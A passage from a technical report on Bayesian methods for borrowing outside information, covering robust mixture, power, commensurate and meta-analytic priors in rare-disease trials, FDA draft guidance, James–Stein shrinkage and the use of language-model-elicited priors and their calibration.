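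where d is the distance between the data average and the informative prior's centre, v is the standard deviation of the informative prior's predictions, and R is how many times wider the vague component's predictions are. Doubling R doubles the odds. As R grows without limit, the informative weight approaches one for any data at all.

The paradox can also affect the five-patient trial. A Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior is a riskier vague component than the flat prior, even though it counts as only 0.02 of a patient. It puts nearly all its probability close to 0% or 100%, so the probability of three responders under it is only 0.4%. Seeing three responders therefore raises the informative component's weight from 0.8 to 0.94, and the estimate is 22% instead of the 47% obtained with the flat prior.

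One common safeguard is a *unit-information prior*, a vague component that carries as much information as one patient. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2025) shows that a much wider component also works if the starting weight on the earlier data is lowered to compensate. In the paper's example, a starting weight of 0.5 with a one-patient component produces the same updated weights as a starting weight of 0.112 with a component worth 1/64 of a patient. But the 0.112 is then hard to interpret as the probability that the earlier data are relevant.

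A one-patient normal component also pulls the estimate toward its own centre. With five new patients, it pulls the estimate a sixth of the way from the data to that centre, however far apart the two are. Weru and colleagues find that a Student component with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, largely removes this problem at extreme conflict but produces slightly more false positives at moderate conflict. Borrowing carries some risk under any setting. Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and Kopp-Schneider (2020) explain in *A decision-theoretic approach to Bayesian clinical trial design and evaluation of robustness* that outside information improves a trial's error rates if it is right and worsens them if it is wrong.

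### Discounting the earlier data

A *power prior* works on the earlier data directly. It raises their likelihood to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

π(θ | D₀, a₀) ∝ L(θ | D₀)^a₀ × π₀(θ)

Here D₀ is the earlier data and π₀ is the vague prior that came before them. As *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* explains, a power of 0 ignores the earlier data and a power of 1 gives a full Bayesian update. Values above 1 would give an earlier patient more weight than a new one, which generally makes no sense.

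*Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* explains that, for response rates, the power multiplies the counts from the earlier data. Suppose the Beta(2, 18) prior came from adding 18 earlier patients, one of whom responded, to a flat prior. The power prior is then Beta(1 + a₀, 1 + 17a₀). With a₀ = 0.5, the 18 patients count as nine, and three responders among the five new patients give an estimate of 28%.

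An analyst who fixes a₀ beforehand discounts the earlier data by the same amount whether or not they conflict with the new data. With a₀ = 0.1, three responders give 47%, as with the mixture. But one responder gives 24%, compared with the mixture's 14%, because the fixed a₀ heavily discounts the earlier data even though they agree with the new result.

*On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, a review, describes two ways to let the data influence a₀. One is to estimate a₀ from the data. In the five-patient trial, the power that best predicts three responders is below 0.01, so this method would discard nearly all the information from the 18 earlier patients because of five new ones. The other is to give a₀ its own prior and update it with Bayes' rule. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, explain that the prior for θ must then be rescaled to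 integrate to one at each value of a₀. Otherwise the earlier data alter the prior on a₀, which may not be uniform even if it looks uniform.

With a uniform prior on a₀, observing three responders lowers the average of a₀ from 0.5 to 0.30 and gives an estimate of 38%. Observing one responder leaves the average almost unchanged, at 0.51. One small comparison between old and new patients provides little information about how far to trust the old patients' data, so the estimate still depends heavily on the prior for a₀.

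A *commensurate prior* instead allows the new patients' true value to differ from the earlier patients' value:

θ_new ~ Normal(θ_old, 1/τ)

The precision τ controls how much the earlier data count. If τ is large, the two values must be close and the earlier data count almost in full, while a τ near zero means they count for almost nothing. An analyst could fix τ but usually gives it a prior, so that the data update it. Chen and colleagues describe a version that puts some probability on a narrow "spike" near τ = 200 and spreads the rest over a "slab" of values mostly below 3. They warn that the meaning of any value depends on the scale of measurement, so these defaults need checking for each problem.

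Suppose τ can only be 200 or 0.01, with equal probability, and the earlier data put θ_old at 0 with a standard error of 1. If the new data average 1, also with a standard error of 1, the probability that τ is 200 rises to 85%. If they average 10, that probability falls almost to zero and the estimate of θ_new is 9.9. With these two values of τ, the commensurate prior is a robust mixture in another form. A gamma distribution for τ would make it a heavy-tailed prior, because θ_new would then have a Student distribution around θ_old.

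The *self-adapting mixture prior* (SAM), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the mixture's starting weight from the new data. *Bayesian dynamic borrowing in group-sequential design for medical device studies* describes its starting point, a margin Δ beyond which a difference between old and new patients would make borrowing inappropriate. The method compares how well the new data fit the earlier value θ_h with how well they fit a value Δ away:

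R = p(y | θ_h) / max{ p(y | θ_h + Δ), p(y | θ_h − Δ) }, and w = R / (1 + R)

With an earlier rate of 10% and a margin of 20 percentage points, the probability of seeing three responders is 0.8% at the earlier rate and 13% at 30%. The starting weight is therefore 0.06. The ordinary mixture update then lowers it to 0.006, giving an estimate of 57%. *Adaptively Combining Randomized and External Control Data Using a Mixture Prior* (2026) applies the method to trials whose control patients fall into several clusters.

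On the same five patients, the methods give quite different answers:

| Method | What sets the discount | One responder | Three responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 18) | No discount | 12% | 20% |
| Power prior, a₀ = 0.5 | The analyst, beforehand | 16% | 28% |
| Power prior, uniform prior on a₀ | Bayes' rule | 17% | 38% |
| Robust mixture, w = 0.8 | Bayes' rule, from a chosen start | 14% | 47% |
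| SAM, Δ = 20 points | The new data, then Bayes' rule | 19% | 57% |
| Beta(1, 1) | Earlier data ignored | 29% | 57% |

### Using the data twice

An analyst who sees a conflict and then weakens the prior uses the same data both to choose the prior and to update it. The objection is that a prior should describe what was known before the data arrived. A prior picked to suit the data can make the result look more certain than it is.

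The analyst chooses both components of a robust mixture prior and the starting weight before seeing the data, and each observation enters the calculation once, through the likelihood. Suppose the first three of five patients respond and the last two don't. The informative component's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.04 after the third patient, then rises to 0.28 after the fifth, the same weight that updating on all five at once gives.

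Switching priors after a failed check can make the estimate depend on the order of the data and on when the analyst checks. Suppose the first two of the five patients respond and the other three don't. An analyst who checks after every patient finds a conflict after the second, switches to the flat prior and ends with an estimate of 43%. An analyst who checks only at the end finds a tail probability of 9.9%, keeps Beta(2, 18) and reports 16%. The mixture gives 25% in any order.

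The same reply applies to heavy-tailed priors, power priors with a fixed a₀ or a prior on it, and commensurate priors, but not to SAM. Chen and colleagues classify SAM as *empirical Bayes*, a method that uses the data to set the prior, and leave it out of their comparison partly for this reason. In the example above, the three responders lowered the weight twice, first through the SAM formula and again in the update. An analyst can fix the formula in advance and simulate its error rates, but the result is not the posterior from any prior that existed before the data. Centring the vague component on the observed average causes a milder version of the problem. Weru and colleagues note that when the component carries one patient's worth of information, this shrinks the posterior variance as if the trial had an extra patient.

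Changing a prior after it conflicts with the data is sometimes acceptable. Nott and colleagues argue that the right response depends on the cause of the conflict. In their example of the misreported experiment, the analyst can adopt a new prior based on the corrected data. When the analyst finds no such error, they point to a proposal by Evans and Jang, in which the analyst lists progressively weaker priors before seeing the data and then moves through the list until the conflict disappears. The choice of prior still depends on the data, but it is limited to that short list.

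Fixing the rule in advance isn't enough if someone chose the earlier data knowing their results. Chiam, König and Posch (2026), in *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, give the example of three past trials whose control groups had response rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. Dropping the third, perhaps because it is old or defined response differently, lowers the average from 20% to 17.5% and makes a new treatment look better. Their simulations show that a robust mixture still passes some of this bias on to the result, because it responds only to disagreement with the new data, and a shift of 2.5 percentage points is usually too small to trigger a response.

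## Borrowing outside data in rare-disease trials

Statisticians call the use of outside data in a trial *borrowing*, and propose it most often when patients are scarce. Under US law, a disease is rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the country. There are between 6,000 and 10,000 such diseases, and fewer than 10% have an approved treatment, according to Kidwell, Roychoudhury and colleagues (2022) in *Application of Bayesian methods to accelerate rare disease drug development*. Some are so rare that recruiting worldwide for several years still produces only a small trial.

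Rett syndrome is a genetic disorder of brain development that mostly affects girls. A Rett trial led by the neurologist Jeffrey Neul compares three existing drugs with one shared placebo group, and each arm has 25 participants, according to Vanderbilt Health. Sharing the placebo group cuts the total from 150 patients to 100. But a conventional comparison of two 25-patient arms has an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect only if the effect is large, about 0.8 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation with the same probability would take 63 patients per arm.

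A wrong prior is also more dangerous when data are scarce. The prior worth 20 patients supplied 80% of the estimate in the five-patient trial, but would supply only 17% with 100 new patients. The conflict checks also showed that a small trial is a poor test of whether the prior is wrong.

### A prior built from three placebo groups

Kidwell and colleagues work through a hypothetical trial in progressive supranuclear palsy, a degenerative brain disease that impairs balance, eye movement, speech and swallowing. The outcome is the one-year change on a disability scale, where a higher score is worse. A conventional design needs 85 patients per arm for a 90% chance of detecting a four-point benefit. The alternative design assigns 85 patients to the drug but only 43 to placebo, and makes up the difference with placebo data from three earlier trials.

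In those trials, 153, 31 and 59 placebo patients worsened by an average of 10.9, 11.4 and 10.5 points respectively. A *meta-analytic-predictive* (MAP) prior treats the true averages of such trials as draws from one distribution. It estimates the centre and spread of that distribution and then predicts the true average in a new trial. Three trials provide little information about the spread, so the result depends partly on the analyst's choice of prior for the spread. Here the prediction is approximately normal, with mean 10.8 and standard deviation 1.19. If the standard deviation between patients is 8, as the design assumes, the prediction carries as much information as about 45 patients rather than the full 243, mostly because the model allows true averages to differ between trials.

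The earlier patients may still differ from the new ones in unexpected ways. Kidwell and colleagues therefore give half the weight to a vague normal prior with mean 15 and standard deviation 10, which carries less information than one patient's data. The combined prior is called a *robust MAP* prior, a form of the robust mixture described above.

The table shows the estimated placebo change for several possible results in the 43 new placebo patients. The last column uses the self-adapting mixture (SAM) with the same two components and a margin of four points.

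| Observed placebo change | MAP | Robust MAP | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 9 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| 7 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

The *type I error rate* is the chance that a trial of an ineffective drug succeeds, and it is conventionally held to 2.5%. *Power* is the chance that a trial of an effective drug succeeds. Kidwell and colleagues report that the robust prior raises power by as much as 14% when the old and new placebo patients have similar outcomes, and that its type I error rate never exceeds 6.3%.

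The 6.3% type I error rate looks like too low an estimate for a real trial. The paper reports inflation when the true placebo change is above 12, which makes sense only if a larger rise in the score counts as a benefit. For a drug meant to slow the disease, the inflation occurs when the true placebo change is below 12. If the new placebo patients worsen less than the earlier ones did, the prior makes the placebo group look sicker than it is, and a useless drug appears to help. With the same priors but a smaller rise counted as the benefit, the error rate peaks at roughly 9%, when the true change is near 7.5. This peak is higher partly because the vague component, centred on 15, is further from the true change, so the new data must differ more from the earlier data before that component outweighs the MAP component. With the MAP prior alone, the error rate is much higher, about 20% at a true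 change of 8.

### The Rett simulations

In *Bayesian Borrowing of External Information in Clinical Trials*, Choi, McNeer, Neul and colleagues (2026) compared the same three priors for Rett syndrome by simulating an adaptive platform trial, which tests several drugs under one protocol and can change course as results arrive. They varied the conflict between the outside data and the trial, the differences among the outside studies, the size of the treatment effect and the SAM margin.

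The MAP prior was the most efficient when the outside and new data were compatible, but had the largest bias when they conflicted substantially. The robust version reduced that bias. SAM was less sensitive to conflict and kept efficiency gains when the data agreed. The palsy table shows the same pattern. At an observed change of 7, the MAP prior moves the estimate by almost two points, while SAM barely moves it.

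Choi and colleagues also found that the SAM margin affected how much the method borrowed but had only a modest effect on error rates and bias. Those error rates and biases are averages over many simulated trials, and the margin can matter more in a single trial. If the observed placebo change is 8 in the palsy example, widening the margin from four points to six raises the SAM estimate from 8.3 to 9.2. Chen and colleagues also note that it is hard to choose a margin that makes SAM comparable with the other priors.

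SAM did well here, but it isn't the best choice everywhere. Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects*, ran a large simulation of methods that borrow the treatment effect itself instead of placebo data. The robust mixture prior and the power prior with a fixed discount did better overall.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2026 covers trials whose main analysis is Bayesian. Such trials predate the guidance. For example, the main analysis for Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infection that the agency approved in 2022, combined data from a phase 3 trial and an earlier phase 2 trial.

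A company that wants to borrow outside data has to address whether a trial without borrowing is feasible and whether the data are relevant. Relevance depends on factors such as the age of the data and whether the patients, outcome measures and background care match those in the new trial. To prevent cherry-picking, FDA asks for the selection rules in advance, any evidence that might suggest the drug doesn't work, and a list of the sources the company left out and why. FDA also says that choosing the borrowing method before anyone has seen the results of the trials to be borrowed can help. Other regulators are taking a similar approach. Chiam and colleagues report that a 2025 draft guideline from the UK's medicines regulator requires companies to fix the set of outside control patients in advance.

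The company then usually has to discount the outside data. FDA gives the example of a drug already tested in adults and now on trial in children. Without a discount, the adult results alone would often meet the criteria for success, regardless of the results in children. The agency describes fixed discounts as simple and dynamic ones as better protection when the outside data conflict with the trial's data, but it doesn't require either.

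Companies should also report the prior's effective sample size. If the prior adapts to the data, this size depends on the trial's results, so FDA wants companies to report it across the whole plausible range of results, with its mean and maximum, and again after the trial.

The company plans for conflict between the prior and the trial data largely by simulating the trial over a broad range of true effects, including no effect, and showing how the analysis performs as the prior becomes more wrong. The same exercise can test a language model. FDA distinguishes the *analysis prior*, which the company will use on the real data, from the *design prior*, which generates the true effects in the simulation. Setting the two priors differently shows what happens when the analysis prior is wrong. After the trial, the report should assess how much the prior and the trial data actually conflicted and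 show the results under different amounts of borrowing.

Some statisticians have measured a prior's influence by how far it pushes the type I error rate above 2.5%. FDA calls this "a poor way of measuring the degree of borrowing" and recommends against it. One reason is that the type I error rate is calculated assuming the drug has no effect, while using a prior from earlier successful trials means assuming that it has one. The other is that a dynamic prior borrows little when the data suggest no effect, so the error rate is of little use for judging how much it borrows in other cases.

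The first reason is sound for a prior on the drug's effect but weaker for borrowed placebo data. The palsy prior describes only how patients fare on placebo, so it is consistent with the drug having no effect. It is still reasonable to ask about the type I error rate for such a prior, although the rate measures the damage from a wrong prior more than the amount of data borrowed.

### Whether borrowing can raise power

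Borrowing is usually justified by the power it adds to a small trial. Whether that gain is legitimate depends on what the type I error rate has to cover. Suppose an earlier trial estimated a drug's effect at 2, with a standard error of 1, and a new trial will have the same standard error. Analysed alone, the new trial succeeds if its estimate is above 1.96. With the earlier result as the prior, the posterior mean is halfway between 2 and the new estimate, and the posterior standard deviation is 0.71. The probability of a benefit then exceeds 97.5% if the new estimate is above 0.77.

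The prior has therefore only lowered the threshold for a positive result. An analyst with no earlier data who set the threshold at 0.77 would get the same power and the same type I error rate, 22%. To bring the error rate back to 2.5%, the analyst using the prior would have to require a posterior probability of 99.7%, which returns the threshold to 1.96 and eliminates the gain in power.

More elaborate priors can't avoid this limit. The earlier data are fixed before the new trial starts, so any borrowing rule amounts to a test on the new data, and in this setting the ordinary test is already the most powerful one with a type I error rate of 2.5%. The same holds for borrowed placebo data with normal outcomes and a known standard deviation, if the error rate must stay at 2.5% for every possible placebo average. *The efficiencies of pilot feasibility trials in rare diseases using Bayesian methods*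 (2025) cites work in which MAP priors reduced the sample size without raising the type I error rate. This is consistent with the limit because the result applies when the old and new data agree, and the error rate can rise when they don't.

The Bayesian reply is that some true values are much more plausible than others, and a trial should be judged by its average performance over the plausible ones. In place of power at a single effect, FDA suggests *Bayesian power*, the chance of success averaged over a prior. It also suggests the share of successful trials in which the drug really works. Here is how the two bars compare on both kinds of measure:

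| | Bar at 1.96 | Bar at 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| Type I error rate with no effect | 2.5% | 22% |
| Power if the effect is 2 | 52% | 89% |
| Bayesian power, if effects follow the prior | 51% | 81% |
| Successes that are false, if effects follow the prior | 0.06% | 0.4% |
| Successes that are false, if effects centre on zero | 4% | 15% |

If the prior is right, borrowing raises the average chance of success by 30 percentage points, and almost no successes are false. If the effects of such drugs are instead centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1, about one success in seven is false. Both sides have the mathematics right but disagree about whether a regulator should rely on the prior when it sets the error rate. The answer should depend on how good the evidence for that prior is.

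In the palsy trial, that evidence is fairly good. The worst case of roughly 9% arises only if the true placebo change is near 7.5, and the MAP prior assigns a probability of about 3 in 1,000 to a value that low. The averages from the three earlier trials were within a point of each other. A regulator who accepts those trials as relevant could reasonably accept the risk. Kidwell and colleagues likewise argue that acceptable error rates depend on a judgement of how likely each conflict is.

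The FDA's draft guidance keeps the type I error rate as a standard for trials with uninformative priors, but lets companies agree on other criteria with the agency when they borrow outside data. In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek call this a major break from the past. They support it, arguing that an assumption of no effect may already contradict the prior information.

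### Criticism of the draft

The guidance was still a draft in mid-November 2026, when Mukherjee (2026), in *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, proposed changes for the final version. Mukherjee objects that the draft never names the MAP prior or its robust form, although both are widely used. A more serious objection is that effective sample size describes how strong a prior is but not how much bias it causes when it is centred in the wrong place. The draft already includes bias among the quantities to report, and Mukherjee wants it to list bias under conflict explicitly. The palsy table shows why, since the MAP prior has an effective sample size of 45 patients in every row, but the error it introduces grows from zero to three points.

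Mukherjee also wants the agency to say when a company should control the type I error rate and when it may rely on the posterior probability, and to set standards for simulation. In its draft, the agency asks only for a large number of simulated trials. With 10,000 trials, an estimated error rate of 2.5% has a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points.

Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming, Holly Janes and Lori Dodd object more fundamentally in a commentary that Gelman (2026) quotes and answers in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*. They warn of "concession of the benefits of randomization", priors that reflect a company's own views, and reliance on unverifiable assumptions. Gelman rejects the first charge because a Bayesian analysis of a randomised trial still uses the randomisation. His answer is right when the prior concerns the drug's effect and the trial keeps its full placebo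 group, but it is less convincing for the palsy design, which replaces 42 randomised placebo patients with data from people who were never randomised against the new drug.

Gelman agrees with the other two charges, that a bad prior can give a bad posterior and that Bayesian analyses need extra assumptions, but replies that priors rest on evidence too. Gelman and colleagues share the worry that companies will choose favourable priors. They suggest that the company should state the prior clearly and that readers should be able to see how much it changed the result.

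By contrast, comments on a separate FDA consultation about the statistics of rare-disease trials supported flexibility in both design and evidence, according to RAPS's *Docket commenters call for flexibility in rare disease trial design and evidence*. A few commenters asked the agency to reconsider its focus on randomised trials. In October 2026 FDA announced a Rare Disease Framework Initiative to rethink how companies develop drugs for these diseases.

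### Borrowing in practice

Published examples are still few. Weru, Calderazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials*, searched two large databases and the citations of the main methods papers for phase II trials that borrowed outside data in their main analysis and made some allowance for differences between those data and their own. Of the 1,282 articles retrieved, 37 qualified, and an update in July 2026 found nine more. The 1,282 articles are search results, not a sample of all phase II trials, so they can't be used to estimate how often such trials borrow.

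Of the 37 trials, 23 borrowed outside data and 14 borrowed between groups within the same trial. Nine of the 23 used a fixed discount, which was the simplest method and the most common. Five used a robust mixture, and three used a MAP prior with no vague component. Only one ran a prior predictive check.

The reports often omit details readers need to judge the borrowing. Twenty-seven trials gave a reason for their prior, 21 stated its parameters, and only 11 tested how the result changed under other priors. Of the 12 trials with a fixed discount, four explained where it came from. One was ODYSSEY, a trial of an HIV drug in children, for which 13 experienced paediatricians set the discount in advance.

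All the trials that used a robust mixture reported the starting weight on the outside data, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.95. Half of them gave no reason for the weight. In the palsy example, with an observed placebo change of 8, a starting weight of 0.1 gives an estimate of 8.3 and a weight of 0.9 gives 9.4. The difference of about one point is a quarter of the benefit the trial is designed to detect.

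## Letting the data decide how far to shrink toward a language model's guess

In the palsy trial, an analyst could count the earlier placebo patients and see how much the three groups differed. A language model's guess comes with no such data. The analyst can ask the model for a margin of error, but if the problem has several unknown quantities, the analyst can also compare the guesses with data on each one. Even if the data are noisy, the analyst can use them to estimate how far the guesses miss on average, and so decide how far to shrink all the estimates toward the guesses.

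### The James–Stein estimator

Suppose an analyst measures p unknown quantities once each, with independent normal errors and a standard error of 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. Its expected squared error is 1, so the expected total is p. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, proved that with three or more quantities it is possible to do better. Five years later James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a simple formula that does so whatever the true values are. Their version shrinks toward zero, but the target can be any set of values m that the analyst fixes before seeing the measurements z:

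estimate = m + (1 − (p − 2)/D) × (z − m)

Here D is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and their targets. With eight quantities, a D of 12 moves the estimates halfway to the targets, and a D of 60 moves them only a tenth of the way. (If D is below p − 2, the factor turns negative, and the usual remedy is to set it to zero and report the targets.)

James and Stein also derive the expected total squared error:

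p − (p − 2)² × E[1/(p − 2 + 2K)]

K is a random count from a Poisson distribution, whose mean is half the total squared distance between the targets and the truth. The subtracted term is always positive, so the total is always below p. For eight quantities it comes to:

| Distance of each target from the truth, in standard errors | Expected total squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 7.0 |
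| 3 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 7.96 |
| No shrinkage | 8 |

Perfect targets cut the error by three quarters, and terrible ones leave it almost unchanged.

The guarantee covers only the total expected squared error. Suppose seven of the eight targets are exactly right and the eighth is off by four standard errors. The expected total falls from 8 to 6.2, but the expected squared error for the eighth quantity rises from 1 to 2.4. An analyst who cares mainly about that quantity is worse off. With only one or two quantities there is no guarantee, because James and Stein show that any estimate that improves on the plain measurement for some true values does worse for others. The five-patient trial therefore can't benefit, since it has a single response rate. The guarantee is also only relative to using no prior, and a different prior might do better still.

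### Choosing the prior's width from the data

Empirical Bayes reaches nearly the same formula by another route. The analyst gives each true value a normal prior centred on its target, with a common standard deviation τ, and lets the data choose τ. As in the conflict check, the prior predictive distribution adds the two variances:

zⱼ ~ Normal(mⱼ, τ² + 1)

The best-fitting τ is the one that makes the observed measurements most probable. That happens when the predictive variance matches the average squared distance from the targets, so

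τ² = D/p − 1, or zero if this is negative

In effect, the analyst widens the prior until the observed distance is no longer surprising. Putting this τ into the ordinary posterior mean gives

estimate = m + (1 − p/D) × (z − m)

with the factor again set to zero if it is negative. The only difference from James and Stein is p in place of p − 2, which shrinks the estimates slightly more. Their calculation also shows when this version keeps the guarantee. A factor of 1 − b/D lowers the total error whenever b is between 0 and 2(p − 2), and b = p meets that condition only with five or more quantities.

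Like SAM, this method uses the data twice, so its intervals can be too narrow. The problem is most obvious with a single quantity. If the measurement falls within one standard error of the guess, τ is zero, and the analyst reports the guess with no uncertainty.

### When a wrong prior still helps

A prior that does not adapt to the data can improve an estimate even when it is wrong. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, use a standard calculation to find how wrong such a prior can be and still help. They consider one quantity and n observations, each with noise s. The prior has standard deviation t, and its centre is a distance d from the true value.

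The prior's share of the estimate is s²/(s² + nt²), the shrinkage fraction from the start of the report. The prior's error d enters the estimate multiplied by that share, and the noise in the data average enters multiplied by the remaining share. Squaring the first and adding the variance of the second gives

expected squared error = (s⁴d² + ns²t⁴) / (s² + nt²)²

Without a prior, the expected squared error is s²/n. Requiring the first to be no larger than the second and cancelling the common terms leaves

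n × (d² − 2t²) ≤ s²

Suppose the language model's guess is off by d, the prior centered on it has standard deviation t, and each observation has standard deviation s. If d² is at most 2t², the prior lowers the expected squared error at every sample size. Otherwise it lowers the error up to n = s²/(d² − 2t²) observations and raises it after that. For s = 1, d = 0.5 and t = 0.3, the switch comes at 1/(0.25 − 0.18), or about 14 observations. With five observations, the prior cuts the error from 0.20 to 0.14. Past 14, the error is at most about 8.5% higher than without a prior. This peak comes at around 40 observations, and the gap then shrinks as the data outweigh the prior.

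A prior that is too narrow is much more dangerous. With the same miss of 0.5 and t = 0.1, the prior does worse than no prior after four observations, and at 20 its expected squared error is 3.5 times as large. The condition d² ≤ 2t² means that the centre may miss by up to 1.4 of the prior's standard deviations. A poor guess is therefore safe to use, at least compared with no prior, if the prior's width reflects how far off the guess may be.

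### The widths that language models give

Language models tend to give intervals that are too narrow when asked how uncertain they are. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 questions. A typical question was what percentage of people in Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. The others covered health, jobs and salaries, and all the answers were figures that someone would have to compute from raw data instead of looking up. The models had to give a 95% interval with each answer, but these intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings.

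If the errors follow a bell curve, 44% coverage means a typical error is about 3.4 times the standard deviation the model gave, and 9% coverage means about 17 times. The limit from the crossover formula is 1.4 times. Even at 3.4 times, a prior would help only until the new observations numbered about a ninth of its supposed effective sample size.

Larger models were more accurate and somewhat better calibrated. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals covered 42.6% of the true values, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning widened the intervals but didn't reliably improve their coverage. Estimates also tended to be too low on questions from a US health survey, where the median estimate was 18% and the true median was 40%.

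Hobor and colleagues correct the intervals with *conformal prediction*, which uses questions with known answers. The method measures each error as a multiple of the original interval's width and finds the multiple large enough to cover 95% of the errors. For a new question, it extends the interval by that many widths on each side of the estimate. The multiple was typically between two and five, which makes the new interval four to ten times as wide as the original. The method also needs at least 15 known answers for each model and subject, which an analyst with a new problem may not have.

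### Early results with AutoElicit

*AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) uses a language model to supply priors for small regressions. A regression predicts an outcome from several features, each with a coefficient, such as how much a person's risk of infection rises with each extra bathroom visit. AutoElicit prompts the model for a mean and a standard deviation for every coefficient, using 100 different wordings of the request, and averages the 100 answers into a mixture prior. Ordinary software then updates that prior with the data.

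The most persuasive test used private data that couldn't have been in any model's training set. Sensors recorded the daily activity of 78 people with dementia, and clinicians analysed urine samples to label 371 days as positive or negative for a urinary infection. These labels are slow and expensive to collect. With the elicited prior, about 15 labels matched the peak accuracy that a standard prior reached 220 days later in the study. Adding three sentences of expert knowledge to the prompt, such as that people with an infection wake more often at night, shifted the relevant coefficients in the right direction.

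Capstick and colleagues also tried putting the data in the prompt and having GPT-3.5-turbo make the predictions itself. Its predictions reliably followed a linear model on only two of five datasets, and its update came close to Bayes' rule on only one of those two. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, but *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that models from several families and release years also update inaccurately when they answer without a reasoning step. These results are a good reason to take only the prior from the language model and compute the update separately.

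These results don't show how much of the benefit came from the language model. Capstick and colleagues compared their priors with a weak baseline, a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Empirical Bayes can also centre every coefficient's prior on zero but estimate its standard deviation from the data, without a language model.

### Hidden names, swapped descriptions and new data

Zou and Liu make that harder comparison. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for a mean and a standard deviation for each regression coefficient. They then fitted regressions with four to ten features to small samples, often of only 20 rows, and measured the prediction error on held-out rows. On each dataset, they compared the elicited prior with the best of several zero-centred priors. They used Claude in five of the six main benchmarks and only Flash-Lite in the remaining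 experiments, so most of the findings come from a small, cheap model.

The clearest gain came on 1,434 New York City house sales from 20 May to 30 June 2026, which neither model could have memorised. With 20 training rows, the prior elicited from Flash-Lite had 5.8% lower error than the best zero-centred prior. The advantage shrank to 3.4% at 35 rows and 2.2% at 50, and disappeared by 100. The models could still have learned during training what usually makes a New York house expensive.

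Results on the other datasets were mixed. With Claude's prior and 20 rows, the error was 3.2% lower on partly simulated California housing data and 0.8% lower on a diabetes dataset, though the diabetes difference is small enough to be chance. On the real California data, the error was 25% higher. A few extreme test rows caused most of the increase, and Claude's prior did best on rows within the range of the training data.

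In one of two controls, Zou and Liu replaced the feature names with labels such as "feature_1" and removed the description of the problem. Claude returned a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every coefficient, and Flash-Lite returned means at or near 0. When the prompt forbade zero, Flash-Lite used a fixed pattern of signs, usually positive for the first feature, negative for the second and positive for the third. These signs were right about half the time. The useful information therefore comes from the names and descriptions, although this control can't separate understanding from recall.

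The other control gives features the wrong descriptions. On the New York data, with neutral column names, Flash-Lite's guesses followed the swapped descriptions in all 20 shuffles. In one such test, the resulting prior did about 10% worse than the plain zero-centred one. When Zou and Liu kept the real column names and shuffled only the descriptions, the guesses hardly changed on 17 of 28 problems, evidently because a meaningful name influences them more than the description beside it.

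Flash-Lite can also work out some of this information. Zou and Liu built three problems from known formulas, such as the one for pressure drop in a pipe, and described each situation without giving the formula. The model got the sign of every relevant coefficient right and gave zero for every irrelevant feature, but the magnitudes were inaccurate.

The models' guesses are wrong in magnitude partly because they tend to reflect how a feature relates to the outcome overall, while a regression coefficient measures its effect with the other features held fixed. For example, houses with more bedrooms usually cost more, but among houses with the same floor area an extra bedroom may add little to the price. On the partly simulated California data, this mismatch accounts for about 97% of the squared distance between Flash-Lite's guesses and the true coefficients. Explaining the distinction in the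 prompt and supplying the correlations between features barely helped.

### Why repeated answers add so little

Asking a model 20 times and averaging would help if each answer had its own random error. Zou and Liu find that the errors are nearly identical. Their correlation was between 0.92 and 0.99 across repeated draws, across rewordings of the prompt and, on average, across the two companies' models. The usual formula for the number of independent answers that K correlated answers are worth is

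K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Twenty answers are worth 1.08 independent ones at a correlation of 0.92 and 1.01 at 0.99. This agrees with what happened when Zou and Liu averaged 20 real answers from Flash-Lite. On the diabetes data, the distance from the true coefficients was 0.72 with one answer and 0.72 with twenty. Averaging 60 answers from 20 rewordings, in the style of AutoElicit, didn't reliably bring the guesses closer either.

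Treating the answers as independent makes the prior too narrow. If an analyst adds up their precisions, 20 answers give a prior about 4.5 times narrower than one answer does, with the same wrong centre. On the diabetes data, the share of true coefficients inside the prior's 90% intervals fell from 76% with one answer to 10% with 20. On the partly simulated California data, it fell from 42% to zero. AutoElicit's mixture avoids this because it averages the answers without adding their precisions, so it doesn't narrow as answers accumulate.

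A second company's model doesn't add independent evidence either, because both models repeat the same textbook associations. When Zou and Liu removed the error that comes from ignoring the other features, the correlations between models on the California data dropped from at least 0.96 to between 0.09 and 0.78. But on a test with randomly chosen true coefficients, the same correction left them at 0.96 or above. Zou and Liu tested only one frontier model, so the correlation between two frontier models is still unknown.

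### Eighteen outside problems

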